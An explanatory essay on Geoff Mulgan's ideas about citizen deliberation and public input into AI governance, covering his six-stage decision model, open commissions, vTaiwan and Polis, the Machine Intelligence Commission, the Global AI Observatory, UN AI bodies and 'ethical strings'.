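# Geoff Mulgan on citizen deliberation and democratic input into AI governance

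## Who is Geoff Mulgan, and how does he think citizens should take part in public decisions?

Sir Geoff Mulgan is a professor at University College London (UCL), where his chair covers collective intelligence, public policy and social innovation. Since 2016 he has argued that the public should take part in decisions about artificial intelligence. Between 1997 and 2004 he directed the UK government's Strategy Unit and served as head of policy in the prime minister's office, according to the OECD's profile *Geoff Mulgan*. In his chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Collective Intelligence for Democracy and Governance* (2023), he recalls that people who had lived with a problem helped design policy in those years, and that homeless people sometimes presented to Cabinet. He was the first chair of Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation. From 2011 to 2019 he ran Nesta,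 the UK's innovation foundation, which built and studied online tools for democracy. He moved to UCL in 2020, and in 2024 he co-founded the Institutional Architecture Lab, which works on the design of new public institutions.

Deliberation is discussion in which people hear evidence and each other's reasons before they judge a question. Its best-known form is the citizens' assembly, in which organisers choose a group by lottery to mirror the population, and the members learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Smaller or shorter versions, such as citizens' juries and deliberative workshops, are called deliberative panels. DemNext wrote in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* (July 2026) that there had been over 1,000 such exercises worldwide, and described them as slow, costly and hard to scale.

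Collective intelligence is a wider idea than deliberation. It is the ability of a group or society to think, learn and decide by combining many people's knowledge, often with the help of machines. A resident who sends in air-quality readings contributes to it without deliberating. Mulgan, who wrote a book on the subject, *Big Mind* (2017), values public participation for people's knowledge as well as their preferences. In his summary of the book, Nesta's *Collective intelligence as humanity's biggest challenge*, he argues that a more connected world does not become cleverer by itself. Crowds can be foolish or biased, and someone has to organise them and pay for that work.

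People who discuss AI and democracy often conflate using AI to improve democracy, for instance by helping officials digest thousands of comments, with using democracy to govern AI. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, addresses the first and concludes that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern such uses well. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, and Sifry, Siu and Tang (2025), in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, address the second and look to citizens' assemblies as a source of legitimacy for AI policy. Mulgan has worked on both. His proposals for a Machine Intelligence Commission and a Global AI Observatory are about governing AI, while much of his writing on digital tools is about improving democracy. His general model of participation is not specific to AI.

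### Six stages of a decision

Mulgan set out that model in *Democracy as collective intelligence*, an essay for an Involve series on what democracy might look like in 15 years' time. The essay is undated. It mentions COVID-19, and two numbers later in the series Wilson, in *The end of politicians?*, looks ahead to the French presidential election of April 2022, so Mulgan probably wrote it in 2021. He calls his approach modest. He wants digital tools to augment democracy rather than transform it, and he doubts that more voting is always better than less. Reformers go wrong, he thinks, when they treat democracy as a single moment of decision. He divides it into six stages, most of which he illustrates from climate policy:

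1. Framing the question: does climate change matter, and is it soluble?
2. Nominating issues on which action might be possible, such as the part housing could play in cutting emissions.
3. Generating options, such as ways to retrofit old houses.
4. Scrutinising the options, for example through cost-benefit analysis or a study of who gains and who loses.
5. Deciding what to do: subsidies, tax breaks or new regulations.
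6. Reviewing what the government has done and judging whether it works.

Mulgan would open the first few stages to many people. He suggests that parliaments draw on a much larger range of experts at these stages, and sometimes let petitioners appear in the chamber to help frame issues and propose options. He thinks the decision itself needs stricter organisation. In referendums, for example, deliberation should always come first, partly to settle the right mix of questions. He would also require a constitutional change to win 60 per cent of the vote and then a confirmatory referendum on specific options.

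In the essay, Mulgan gives a brief reason for treating the stages differently, which is that on contentious topics it is better to keep analysis and the search for options apart from advocacy and decision. He had given fuller reasons at Nesta in 2015, in *Designing digital democracy*. He argued there that input from even 1 per cent of the public can greatly improve a decision, provided that organisers keep checking how unrepresentative that 1 per cent is. He would allow anonymity early in a consultation, since a good idea is useful whoever sends it in. As the decision comes near, he would ask people to prove their identity, because a vote counts only if the voter is entitled to cast it. He also thinks crowds are bad at combining separate policies into a coherent programme. Elected politicians still make the final decision, whatever the organisers intend. In Iceland, a commission drafted a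 new constitution with online contributions from the public and voters endorsed it in a referendum, but a newly elected parliament rejected it.

*Digital Democracy* (Simon, Bass and colleagues, 2017), a survey Mulgan co-wrote at Nesta, offers both evidence for opening the early stages to the public and a warning about it. In a French consultation on pesticides, one contributor spotted a loophole that would have let local authorities escape the restrictions, and the law's drafters closed it. Finland tried something close to Mulgan's approach of opening the early stages and closing the later ones. Its environment ministry invited the public to map problems and suggest solutions for a law on off-road traffic, then left evaluation and drafting to experts. More than 700 people registered and sent in over 500 ideas. The experts had no good way to rank them, since the citizens who might have helped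 had no part in that stage, and the law stalled.

### The open commission

Mulgan's design for an inquiry, the open commission, handles the handover better because it keeps members of the public alongside the experts throughout. In the Involve essay, he describes it as a hybrid of a citizens' assembly and an expert commission, and as a modern successor to the Royal Commission, the traditional British form of high-level public inquiry. A small core of "prime commissioners" leads the work, and a much larger circle of associate commissioners helps to synthesise the evidence and shape options. A panel that represents the public sits beside both groups.

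The commission first tries to establish what the problem is, before anyone argues for a remedy. It then explores a small range of options and finally makes recommendations to parliament, which remains free to reject them. Open sessions, held online and in person around the country, inform every stage. Mulgan wants few such commissions at a time, so that each gets serious attention from the press and the public.

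He proposed this for long-term dilemmas that the main British parties struggle with. His leading example is social care reform, and he also names pensions, climate change, local government finance and infrastructure funding. He did not propose it for AI, though that would be a fairly natural extension of his idea.

Mulgan's sketch does not say how large the panel should be, how organisers should select it, or what should happen if the panel and the commissioners disagree. The last gap matters because, if the commissioners can overrule the panel, the public's role is only advisory at both stages, first to the commission and then to parliament.

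It is also unclear who would set one up. Mulgan admitted in the essay that he had found British MPs and peers surprisingly incurious about reforms elsewhere, and he has not become more hopeful. In November he wrote *Democracy is stuck in the 19th century* (Mulgan, 2026) about the Labour politician Andy Burnham's promise of electoral reform. He calls it a Catch-22 that any change to democracy needs the consent of the people who have benefited from the old system.

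### Nesta's work on digital democracy

Much of what Mulgan believes about participation comes from his years at Nesta. The foundation led D-CENT, a European project that built online tools for proposing ideas and making decisions, and tried some of them in Madrid, Barcelona, Helsinki and Reykjavik. In the broader 2017 survey, Simon and colleagues defined digital democracy as the practice of democracy with digital tools, sorted it into ten kinds of activity, from informing citizens to letting them make decisions, and examined 13 cases in parliaments, cities and political parties.

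They found that digital tools close to everyday democracy had mostly drawn small, unrepresentative groups, often on marginal issues. France's Digital Republic Bill attracted over 21,000 participants, and the government incorporated 90 of their contributions and 11 new articles into the text, but 77 per cent of those who answered a follow-up survey were men. Brazil's lower house had about 37,000 registered users on its portal by September 2016, but only 30 deputies, 6 per cent of the chamber, had ever used it. Going digital did not make participation cheaper or quicker to run in any of the cases. They advise winning over decision-makers before spending much, telling people what will happen to their input, and keeping up traditional outreach.

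It is less clear how much to trust the explanations of success. Simon and colleagues call some of their findings tentative, citing a lack of data and formal evaluations, and they relied heavily on interviews with the people who had set up and run the projects.

In *Upgrading democracy*, the Nesta post that launched the survey, Mulgan wrote that reformers had too often assumed technology was the solution, when what mattered was combining it with new forms of organisation. The best projects, he wrote, mixed online and offline work and diagnosed problems before proposing solutions, the same sequence he later set out for the open commission. He left Nesta in 2019, before its recent workshops on AI.

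### Taiwan and Polis

The case that impressed him most was vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers from the civic technology group g0v built after students occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014. Simon and colleagues describe four steps. Participants first share facts and agree on definitions. They then give their opinions, using Polis if there are many participants. Polis is an online tool that groups people by how they vote on short statements and shows which statements win support across groups. Next, representatives of the main interests hold a live-streamed meeting in person to draw up recommendations. Finally, the government or parliament decides whether to adopt them.

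Polis shows a participant one statement at a time, and the participant chooses agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement. People can only add new ones, which removes most of the reward for picking a fight. An invented example with six people and four statements about ride-hailing gives the idea (A is agree, D disagree, P pass):

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Finn | Total agreeing | Cross-group score |
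|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers should hold a taxi licence | A | A | A | A | D | D | 4 of 6 | 0.21 |
| The city should cap the number of cars | A | A | A | A | D | D | 4 of 6 | 0.21 |
| Fares should rise and fall with demand | D | D | D | D | A | A | 2 of 6 | 0.13 |
| Every driver should insure passengers | A | A | D | P | A | A | 4 of 6 | 0.38 |

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain the calculation. The software turns each agree into +1, each disagree into −1 and each pass into 0. It places people on a two-dimensional map so that those who vote alike sit close together, and then divides the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly. Here Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev form one group, and Eva and Finn the other. (A real conversation needs more statements, since Polis drops anyone who has voted on fewer than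 seven.)

For each statement, Polis then estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree. It adds one to the group's agree votes and two to its total votes, then divides the first number by the second. It multiplies the results for all the groups together, which gives 3/6 × 3/4, or about 0.38, for insurance and 5/6 × 1/4, or about 0.21, for the taxi licence. Four people out of six support each statement, so a simple count would rank them equal. Polis ranks insurance well above the taxi licence because it has support in both groups, and a large group cannot push a statement to the top by its numbers alone.

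In vTaiwan's consultation on UberX, Uber's ride-hailing service, 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements, according to Simon and colleagues. Each person voted on about 27 statements on average, and Polis, the software used for the voting, filled in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. The government later agreed to ratify six points on ride-sharing from the consultation.

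The opinion groups that Polis reports depend partly on settings. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and found that developers and conveners both shape the result. Conveners do so through the opening statements, the moderation and the choice of whom to invite. When vTaiwan took up AI regulation, the final report identified five opinion groups, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), and five is the most the software can show. Gelauff advises conveners to analyse the votes again themselves after a conversation closes.

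Polis on its own is also a limited form of deliberation, because people see one another's positions but don't discuss the reasons for them. In vTaiwan, that discussion happens mostly at the live-streamed meeting.

The main lesson Mulgan took from Taiwan was to link online deliberation to formal legislation through a series of stages, an approach he praises in the Involve essay. In 2021 he spoke at a seminar with Audrey Tang, the g0v volunteer who had become Taiwan's digital minister. Ward (2021), in *Democracy as technology*, reports him as saying there that Taiwan had its platforms, and public trust in them, before the pandemic, and that the UK did not.

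Mulgan has sometimes overstated how many people vTaiwan involves. In the Routledge chapter he writes of "vTaiwan involving millions in decision-making", but the survey he co-wrote put its Polis discussions at between 350 and 2,300 people. The larger figure fits Join, the government's later platform, which half of Taiwan's citizens subscribe to, according to Small and colleagues. In *Trailblazers of digital participation*, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung finds that vTaiwan favours educated people who are comfortable with technology, that it now deals mainly with digital policy, and that the government can refuse to discuss an issue there.

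### A repertoire of tools

Mulgan argues that countries should use a range of tools rather than simply copy Taiwan or rely on any other single solution. He made this case in a November 2023 lecture, which the GovLab summarised in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Enhanced Democracy with Sir Geoff Mulgan* (2023). His examples included Taiwan's online consultations, Austria's use of AI in climate policy, software that synthesises evidence, and air-quality data that residents collect and officials combine with their own. He also wanted research on personal AI assistants that could examine candidates' policies and track records for voters, and said that very little of the money going into AI was going into democracy.

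Mulgan gives his reasons for the list in the 2015 guide. Issues differ in how much the public knows about them and in how far people's views rest on fixed moral beliefs, and a method that suits one issue can do harm on another. Most people know enough to have a view on gay marriage, but Mulgan thinks a new forum on it would mainly air opinions people already hold. Monetary policy calls for tools that find more experts and filter out mere opinion. He sees a middle group of scientific questions with an ethical side and wide public interest, such as stem cell research, genomics and the use of personal data. For these he thinks open public deliberation may be important, both to educate people and to make the decision legitimate. He would start with small groups who study the facts intensively, then bring in the wider public through the mass media as well as the internet.

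## What place does he give the public in governing AI?

Mulgan wants open public deliberation on scientific questions that have an ethical side, and AI seems to be one of them. But his main proposals for governing AI are designs for expert institutions, and they give the public a smaller part than his general writing on democracy suggests. He has mostly offered people a role in supplying these institutions with knowledge and advice, rather than in making decisions.

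### The Machine Intelligence Commission

In February 2016 Mulgan gave a talk at the Alan Turing Institute in London that became the paper *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*. He called for a new public body able to "interrogate, inspect and influence" the development of algorithms, machine learning and uses of big data. If a bank's software turned down an unusual number of loan applicants from one part of town, such a commission could presumably question the bank, examine the software and press for changes. In an account of Nesta's AI work written around late 2017, he said the commission would guide behaviour, norms and rules, and have some formal powers to investigate and act.

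He took human fertilisation, biotechnology and energy as models, fields where he thought Britain had learned how to earn trust and grow new industries. The UK's fertility regulator, for instance, licenses clinics and embryo research. He saw genetically modified crops and personal health data as warnings, because a lack of trust had held up progress in both.

In a Cambridge lecture, which the university's Centre for Science and Policy summarised in *Dr S T Lee Public Policy Lecture 2017* (2017), Mulgan said the commission should combine a better understanding of where the technology was going, the reduction of risks, and public engagement. Otherwise, he argued, crises and scandals would probably become a major barrier to progress. "Engagement" could mean anything from an exhibition to a citizens' jury. The most natural reading is that the commission would inspect AI on the public's behalf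 and the public would advise it.

In July 2018 Nesta announced that the government was carrying out the proposal through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). That was a generous description, because the centre's job seems to have been helping organisations to use AI well, which is quite different from interrogating and inspecting them. When Rishi Sunak's government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, its notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, described the unit's role as developing tools and techniques that enable responsible adoption of AI. A minister later told Parliament that the remit had not changed with the name, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

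It did not last as a single body either. In January 2025 its parent department divided it, as the unit explained in a farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Work on AI in the public sector went to the Government Digital Service, work on checking AI products went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the team that studied public attitudes went to Digital Inclusion. Mulgan had wanted to join engagement to the study of risk, but the split separated them. Then in the summer of 2026 a new prime minister abolished the department. Penketh reports in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that digital inclusion now belongs to the culture department, while a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government will drive strategy on AI for growth and public services.

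### The call of 2018

Nesta made its claim about the CDEI in a press release for FutureFest, its London festival, where Mulgan called for three shifts in AI policy. He wanted more public money for AI that serves the public, including tools that directly empower citizens, consumers and workers. He wanted more public engagement, like the sessions Nesta was already trying on AI and health. Nesta warned in the release of a growing backlash without such engagement. He also wanted the UK to lead a global debate on principles, codes of conduct and new institutions.

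The release rested partly on two online YouGov surveys from June 2018, each of just over 2,000 British adults. They found that 41 per cent thought AI was at least as great a threat to mankind as nuclear weapons, and 52 per cent supported either regulating AI internationally or limiting it to certain countries. These figures are now dated, and they were a weak guide to policy even then because the second question combined two quite different measures. Researchers have since asked about law directly. Davies, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 72 per cent of people in the UK wanted AI legislation in 2025, up from 62 per cent in 2023.

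In Nesta's release, Mulgan took the poll as confirmation that distrust could hold AI back, as he thought it had held back GM crops and nuclear power.

### Does engagement exist to win acceptance?

The commission and the 2018 call rest on the same argument. Society will get the full benefit of AI only if people trust it, and they will trust it, with good reason, only if an institution with real powers examines the technology and involves them. So the institution must come first, and industry should welcome it.

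The historical evidence for this is thin, because it comes from a few technologies that differ in more than their regulators. Couples who had a child through fertility treatment could see what they gained, while shoppers in the 1990s could see little benefit to themselves from GM crops. Public trust may depend on benefits as much as on institutions. Mulgan partly grants this, since he said in 2018 that the GM and nuclear industries had not thought hard enough about who benefits.

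A more serious worry is that the argument makes deliberation a means of winning acceptance for AI. If a citizens' panel is meant to help AI spread smoothly, then a panel that hears the evidence and says no has failed, and its organisers have a reason to avoid questions on which people might reject AI. Mulgan's wording sometimes invites this reading, as when he wanted a change "so that the public are convinced that AI really will enhance their lives". Others link public trust to economic policy more bluntly. *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025) describes a Tony Blair Institute paper which warns that a lack of trust will undermine the British government's growth agenda.

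Mulgan's own work contains a partial reply. In 2018 he wanted AI itself to change. He complained that most funding had come from the military and then from big business, and that developers had designed very little AI to empower citizens. On that account, the public's distrust was reasonable, and the remedy was to build different kinds of AI. He had also asked in 2016 for "informed" trust. A commission that inspects systems will sometimes find bad ones, and people who read its findings should then trust those systems less.

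Nesta went further while Mulgan ran it. In a 2018 post on the government's AI sector deal, it called for a rebalancing of power and for a say for the people whose data companies use. It pointed to data cooperatives, which give their members a narrow but real power to set the conditions on which researchers may use their data. *How to involve the public in the development of artificial intelligence*, written for Nesta by Mulgan's colleague Tom Saunders, gives three practical reasons for involving the public, including better research and more ethical AI. Saunders also argues that a wider group ought to take part as a matter of social justice, because AI will affect everyone and a tiny group makes the important decisions about it. This reason holds even when involving people slows a project down, but it is Saunders's argument and can't simply be attributed to Mulgan.

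Mulgan wrote in *Design, Policy and Government*, a set of slides from December 2025 on the design of government as a whole, that the public need ways to "provide feedback, input and share in decisions". He again justified this by trust: 69 per cent of people who feel they have a say trust their national government, compared with 22 per cent of those who feel they have none. These figures don't show that having a say builds trust, because people who already trust a government may be more likely to believe that it listens to them.

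So he has a good answer to the charge that he wants public relations, but he is less clear about what should happen when a well-informed public still refuses a technology that ministers and companies want.

### The Global AI Observatory

Five years after he asked Britain to lead on new global institutions, Mulgan helped to design one. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body that would give governments facts and analysis about AI. Mulgan wrote it with Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Joshua Tan of the Metagovernance Project, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which tests ways of bringing public input into AI development.

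Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. GAIO would have to work much faster. It would have six activities:

- a standard global database of incidents involving AI;
- a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, judged by how many people they affect, for how long and with what at stake;
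- shared data on spending, uses and other basic facts;
- working groups on the effects of AI in areas such as jobs, education and health care;
- options for regulation, including model laws that countries could adapt;
- an annual report, with forecasts mainly about technologies likely to come into use in the next two or three years.

As one of its methods, GAIO could use collective intelligence to gather "inputs from thousands of scientists and citizens", which the proposal calls essential for tracking new capabilities as they emerge. This is sensible because developers do not foresee everything that people will do with a model, and a teacher or a nurse may notice a new ability or a new kind of failure before any laboratory does. If thousands of them report what they see, analysts can pick out patterns. The proposal also suggests rewarding whistleblowers, as the United States does.

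This supplies knowledge but involves no deliberation. The rest of the design gives citizens little direct role. Member organisations, including governments, scientific bodies and universities, would nominate the contributors, and scientists would do the primary work. Governments would decide what to do about the findings, because the authors thought GAIO would be more legitimate if it concentrated on facts and analysis.

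Mulgan and Siddarth set out the same plan in an essay for the magazine Noema, though the "I" in it is evidently Mulgan, who thanks Siddarth and the others for their help. He expects the world to create many kinds of AI regulator, often with "a remit to discuss and explain the dilemmas to the public". His list of eight broad types of response to AI's harms, from bans and licensing to voluntary codes, includes public education but not public deliberation. He says GAIO's legitimacy would come from the support of governments, the endorsement of scientists and, above all, the quality of its work.

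One can defend this on Mulgan's own principles. His six-stage model of a decision opens the early stages to many people, and GAIO works almost entirely on those stages. But he also thinks that framing a question involves judgement as well as fact. Somebody has to choose which systems are important enough for the registry and which effects deserve a working group, and an ordinary person's view of what matters is relevant to both choices. His open commission would have put a representative panel beside the experts for this sort of work, but GAIO has no such panel.

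### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

The United Nations has since built something close to the scientific part of GAIO, though the proposal shouldn't get the credit, since the Noema essay itself notes that the idea of an IPCC for AI had been around for several years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions, who serve in a personal capacity, according to CADE (2026), a civil society project on digital policy. The panel launched a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 to give governments a shared base of evidence. It will also issue regular assessments and shorter briefs as AI develops, which goes some way towards the speed that Mulgan and his co-authors wanted. The United Nations says these are for policymakers and the public. This makes the public readers of the panel's work, whereas GAIO would at least have asked them for observations.

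Governments discuss the panel's findings at a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN member states agreed to create it in September 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Individuals could advise in writing beforehand, and the United Nations (2026) counted over 1,500 submissions from governments, companies, civil society and individuals. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* lists governments, civil society, the private sector, academia and the technical community as participants in the sessions, so members of the public outside these groups had no obvious way to take part.

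Campaigners want to change that with a standing Citizens' Track. In the submission that Davies published for Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for a public say over data, they asked the UN to proceed in steps. The scientific panel would address gaps in the evidence on public attitudes. The Dialogue would identify questions that need wider deliberation and invite citizens' assemblies around the world to take them up, with the results feeding into the 2027 session. Later, a transnational assembly would have a fixed place in the proceedings. The public's input would still be advisory, but the track would report back on what officials had done with it.

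Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) sketched another option, deliberative review, in which regional panels of the public give their views on a scientific report or a global summit and can send delegates. This would suit a body like GAIO well and bring GAIO closer to Mulgan's open commission. Scientists would still establish the facts, and citizens would advise on which matter most.

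So far the Citizens' Track is a campaign. Its supporters launched it at a roundtable at the Geneva Graduate Institute on the second day of the Dialogue (Connected by Data, 2026). The co-chairs' four areas of agreement, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, do not mention citizens' assemblies. They do include "multistakeholder engagement", but that phrase usually refers to organisations. Even among organisations, civil society groups complained of few chances to deal directly with governments, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance*. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

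### Mulgan on AI institutions in 2026

Mulgan's recent essays are angrier and mainly target the companies. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) asks why the world worried so much about AI and did so little to govern it. Part of his answer is that the industry's leaders face a contradiction. They have to say that AI will transform the world to raise capital, but if it will, private companies are hardly the right institutions to guide it. He thinks they distract people from this contradiction, for example by funding university centres on ethics but never on governance, which draws clever people away from work on enforceable rules.

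He counts the 2023 Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute that came out of it as a prime example, though he calls the institute's testing of models important. This seems harsh, since testing models is close to the inspection he asked for in 2016. "So little" is also an exaggeration, because his Noema essay had credited the European Union with detailed laws and China with strict rules.

He returned to the subject in September 2026 in Philea's *The trouble with our institutions*, written with Juha Leppänen, his co-founder at the Institutional Architecture Lab. They contrast "powerful, autocratic businesses" with the weak or missing institutions that ought to protect the public interest from them. They urge foundations and civil society to help design better institutions, and mention that the lab's own projects include new national institutions to regulate AI.

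This gives Mulgan a better answer to the worry about acceptance than he had in 2018. If the trouble is that a few companies hold too much power, a country needs a strong public body even when its people are content with AI. But the argument supports public institutions in general, and an ordinary regulator answerable to ministers would satisfy it. To justify a panel of citizens, he needs the further premise that experts have no special authority on some of the choices. Mulgan (2026), in *Robots are questions as well as answers*, comes close to supplying it when he writes that robots raise many questions "much more social and political than technological in nature".

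## What does he think public deliberation can and cannot settle about AI?

In his last year at Nesta, Mulgan (2019) defended a view close to the premise that experts have no special authority over some choices about AI. *AI ethics and the limits of code(s)* criticised the lists of ethical principles that companies, governments and institutes were publishing. One inventory had collected more than 80 such lists. Mulgan thought they were perfectly sensible, and Nesta had written some itself, but he objected that they treat ethics as a matter of deducing answers from principles.

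Mulgan argued that answers can't simply be deduced from principles such as autonomy, justice and transparency, because these principles often conflict. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its software treats ethnic groups fairly has to record its patients' ethnicity, which some of them would rather keep private. Nobody can derive the right balance between fairness and privacy from either principle.

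Mulgan thinks people resolve such conflicts by interpreting particular cases, as doctors and ethicists have done in medicine for decades. He compares this to case law, in which judges settle one dispute at a time and general rules develop from their decisions. Speed limits, driving tests and drink-driving laws emerged from a long argument about how to enjoy cars without too much harm, and no one could have deduced them from a code.

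If ethics works like this, expertise in principles carries less authority, and ordinary people can do much of the ethical reasoning. Mulgan wrote that when Nesta took members of the public through real dilemmas about data and AI in health, they reasoned in subtle ways and soon dropped the crude choice between AI and privacy. However, Mulgan headed Nesta, which ran the sessions, and he gave no figures. He also credited "well-curated conversations", so some of the subtlety may have come from the people who chose the cases and briefed the participants.

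A company whose model answers millions of people a day also can't put each kind of request to a panel, so it needs general rules in advance. Case law produces such rules because judges write down their reasons and follow earlier decisions. Citizens' panels would need someone to do the same for them.

### Ethical strings

Mulgan calls the product of these conversations an "ethical string", a conditional judgement that a use of AI is acceptable under stated constraints and with a stated overseer. Everyone accepts that they will have to reconsider the judgement if a stated trigger is reached.

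Suppose a hospital wants software to sort photographs of suspicious moles, so that dermatologists see the likeliest cancers first. A panel of patients might agree on this string:

- Use: the software may rank the photographs by urgency.
- Constraint: it may change a patient's place in the queue but never remove anyone, and the supplier may not keep the photographs.
- Overseer: a committee of doctors and patients checks the results every three months.
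- Trigger: the hospital suspends the ranking and recalls the panel if the software gives low priority to more than 5 per cent of confirmed cancers, or if that error is more than twice as common in patients with dark skin as in patients with light skin.

In the first three months the hospital confirms 200 cancers, 160 in patients with light skin and 40 in patients with dark skin. The software had given low priority to 4 of the 160 (2.5 per cent) and 3 of the 40 (7.5 per cent). The overall rate of 7 in 200, or 3.5 per cent, is within the limit, so the hospital would have carried on if the string had contained only that limit. But the error is three times as common in patients with dark skin, so the hospital has to stop and recall the panel.

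A statistician would point out that three errors are so few that they could be chance. But statistics can't settle whether to suspend a useful tool on weak evidence of unfairness, since waiting and suspending could each harm some patients. The panel's view of what matters is relevant to that choice.

An ethical string depends on the overseer's power to enforce it. By the time the software reaches the trigger, the hospital may have let go the staff who used to sort the photographs. Mulgan's proposal for "anticipatory regulation" would help, though he did not connect it to ethical strings. He argued for it in a January 2024 interview, Carnegie Council's *Cuando la ciencia se encuentra con el poder, con Geoff Mulgan* (2024). Powerful regulators would grant temporary, conditional licences, track what happened, and review each licence after perhaps a year. Such a licence has nearly the same parts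 as a string, but it is legally enforceable.

### Would different cultures agree?

Critics in China and elsewhere had objected that Western codes of AI ethics clash with Confucian, Hindu or Islamic values. Mulgan conceded in 2019 that the codes can look culturally narrow, but he guessed that the differences "won't be that great" once people work through specific examples and involve the public.

This view has some merit, because people often agree on what to do for different reasons. Someone who stresses duty to family and someone who stresses individual consent might both insist that a doctor confirm a machine's diagnosis. Attaching conditions also leaves room for compromise, because two countries can permit the same use but set different triggers.

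But one of Mulgan's favourite examples counts against him. He told the Carnegie Council that while Britain licensed research on human fertilisation, other countries gave much more rigid answers, such as banning stem cell research. Countries disagreed even though the case was specific. He could reply that legislatures made those decisions, and that panels of the public might have disagreed less. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, suggests in her August 2026 essay that even a global consultation that asked the public directly about AI might find regional differences, with Westerners stressing individual privacy and precaution, and people in Africa and India stressing development and control over their own data.

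The guess is most plausible for practical uses like the mole software and least plausible for cases that depend on a firmly held belief, such as one about the moral status of an embryo. Mulgan had made a similar distinction in his 2015 guide to digital democracy. Organisers could test the guess by giving the same cases to panels in several countries and comparing the strings they produce.

### The science-politics paradox

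The 2019 essay was mainly about experts in ethics. In *When Science Meets Power*, Mulgan turned to scientists and their relations with government. He describes a "science-politics paradox" in which only politics can guide science, but politics in its present form is badly suited to doing so.

Mulgan argues that scientific evidence can't settle how to weigh competing interests. In *Lessons unlearned* (Mulgan, 2023), he recalled the British government's claim to be following the science during the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists could map the pandemic and design vaccines, but they had no method for balancing children's interests against old people's, or safety against the economy. In Jericho Chambers' *An Uneasy Interdependence*, a January 2024 interview, he said that science is fantastic at telling you what is but "can't tell you what matters". He applies this to AI, arguing that any decision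 on whether governments should license large language models will have to be political as well as scientific. A laboratory might estimate how far a model would help someone make a weapon, but it could not work out how much of that risk is worth accepting for the sake of better medicine.

Mulgan writes that it is not obvious that scientists can be trusted to govern themselves, "any more than the military can be put in charge of wars". The journalist Helen Pearson quotes the line in *The Science-Politics Power Struggle*, her review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. She also discusses an example of how researchers' priorities can differ from the public's. Patients with arthritis of the knee wanted research on physiotherapy and ways of coping, while 80 per cent of clinical trials were on drugs.

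That leaves politicians, who have the authority to steer science but usually no training for it. According to Issues in Science and Technology, when Mulgan's team in Tony Blair's government asked scientists to review the evidence on a policy quickly, the scientists were so conscious of what they didn't know that they could not recommend anything. The policymakers went ahead anyway, untroubled by how little they themselves knew.

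The strongest part of the argument is the claim that evidence can't settle what matters, but it doesn't follow that a panel of citizens should settle it. Most of Mulgan's remedies concern politicians and institutions: training academies for politicians, parliamentary bodies that continuously assess science, and scientists who serve as ministers and answer for their decisions. In the Carnegie Council interview, he gave the public a smaller role, suggesting a curriculum for them too because they have to "make decisions about decisions" even when they don't make the laws.

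### Experts, citizens and governments

One can infer a division of work from this, though Mulgan does not set it out for AI in this form. Experts would establish what AI systems do and what might happen next, as in his plan for a Global AI Observatory. Citizens would deliberate about what matters and under what conditions a use of AI is acceptable. Elected governments would make the decisions, pass the laws and answer for the results, and regulators would apply the laws to new cases.

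The main support for this reading is his account of British fertility policy. He told the Carnegie Council that there was a huge public debate more than 30 years ago about what scientists should be allowed to do. Parliament then debated it at greater length than any scientific question since, and set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The regulator decides what is lawful and has a duty to explain its reasoning to the public as it makes decisions. Mulgan asks why nobody created anything like it for the internet or AI.

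The citizens' share is the least certain part of the inference, because a national debate is much looser than a panel that hears evidence. Mulgan does favour panels for hard questions. When Jericho Chambers asked him how to discuss a topic without polarising people, he named citizens' assemblies and Polis. He hoped people who felt they had taken part in a decision would see it as fair even if they disagreed with it. So he thinks deliberation can succeed without agreement. But an assembly has room for very few people, and it is not clear why the millions outside it should feel they took part. He looks to online tools to involve them.

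Xiyue (2026) draws a similar but more exact division in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Xiyue argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because these questions need no technical diagnosis and benefit from slow discussion. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly can help set the limits of their powers beforehand and judge afterwards whether the institutions acted legitimately.

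This scheme is attractive because it gives each job to whoever has the time and knowledge for it, without assuming that citizens are wise about technology or that experts can't be trusted. It also fits Mulgan's distinction between what is and what matters, and an emergency power with limits set in advance looks a lot like an ethical string.

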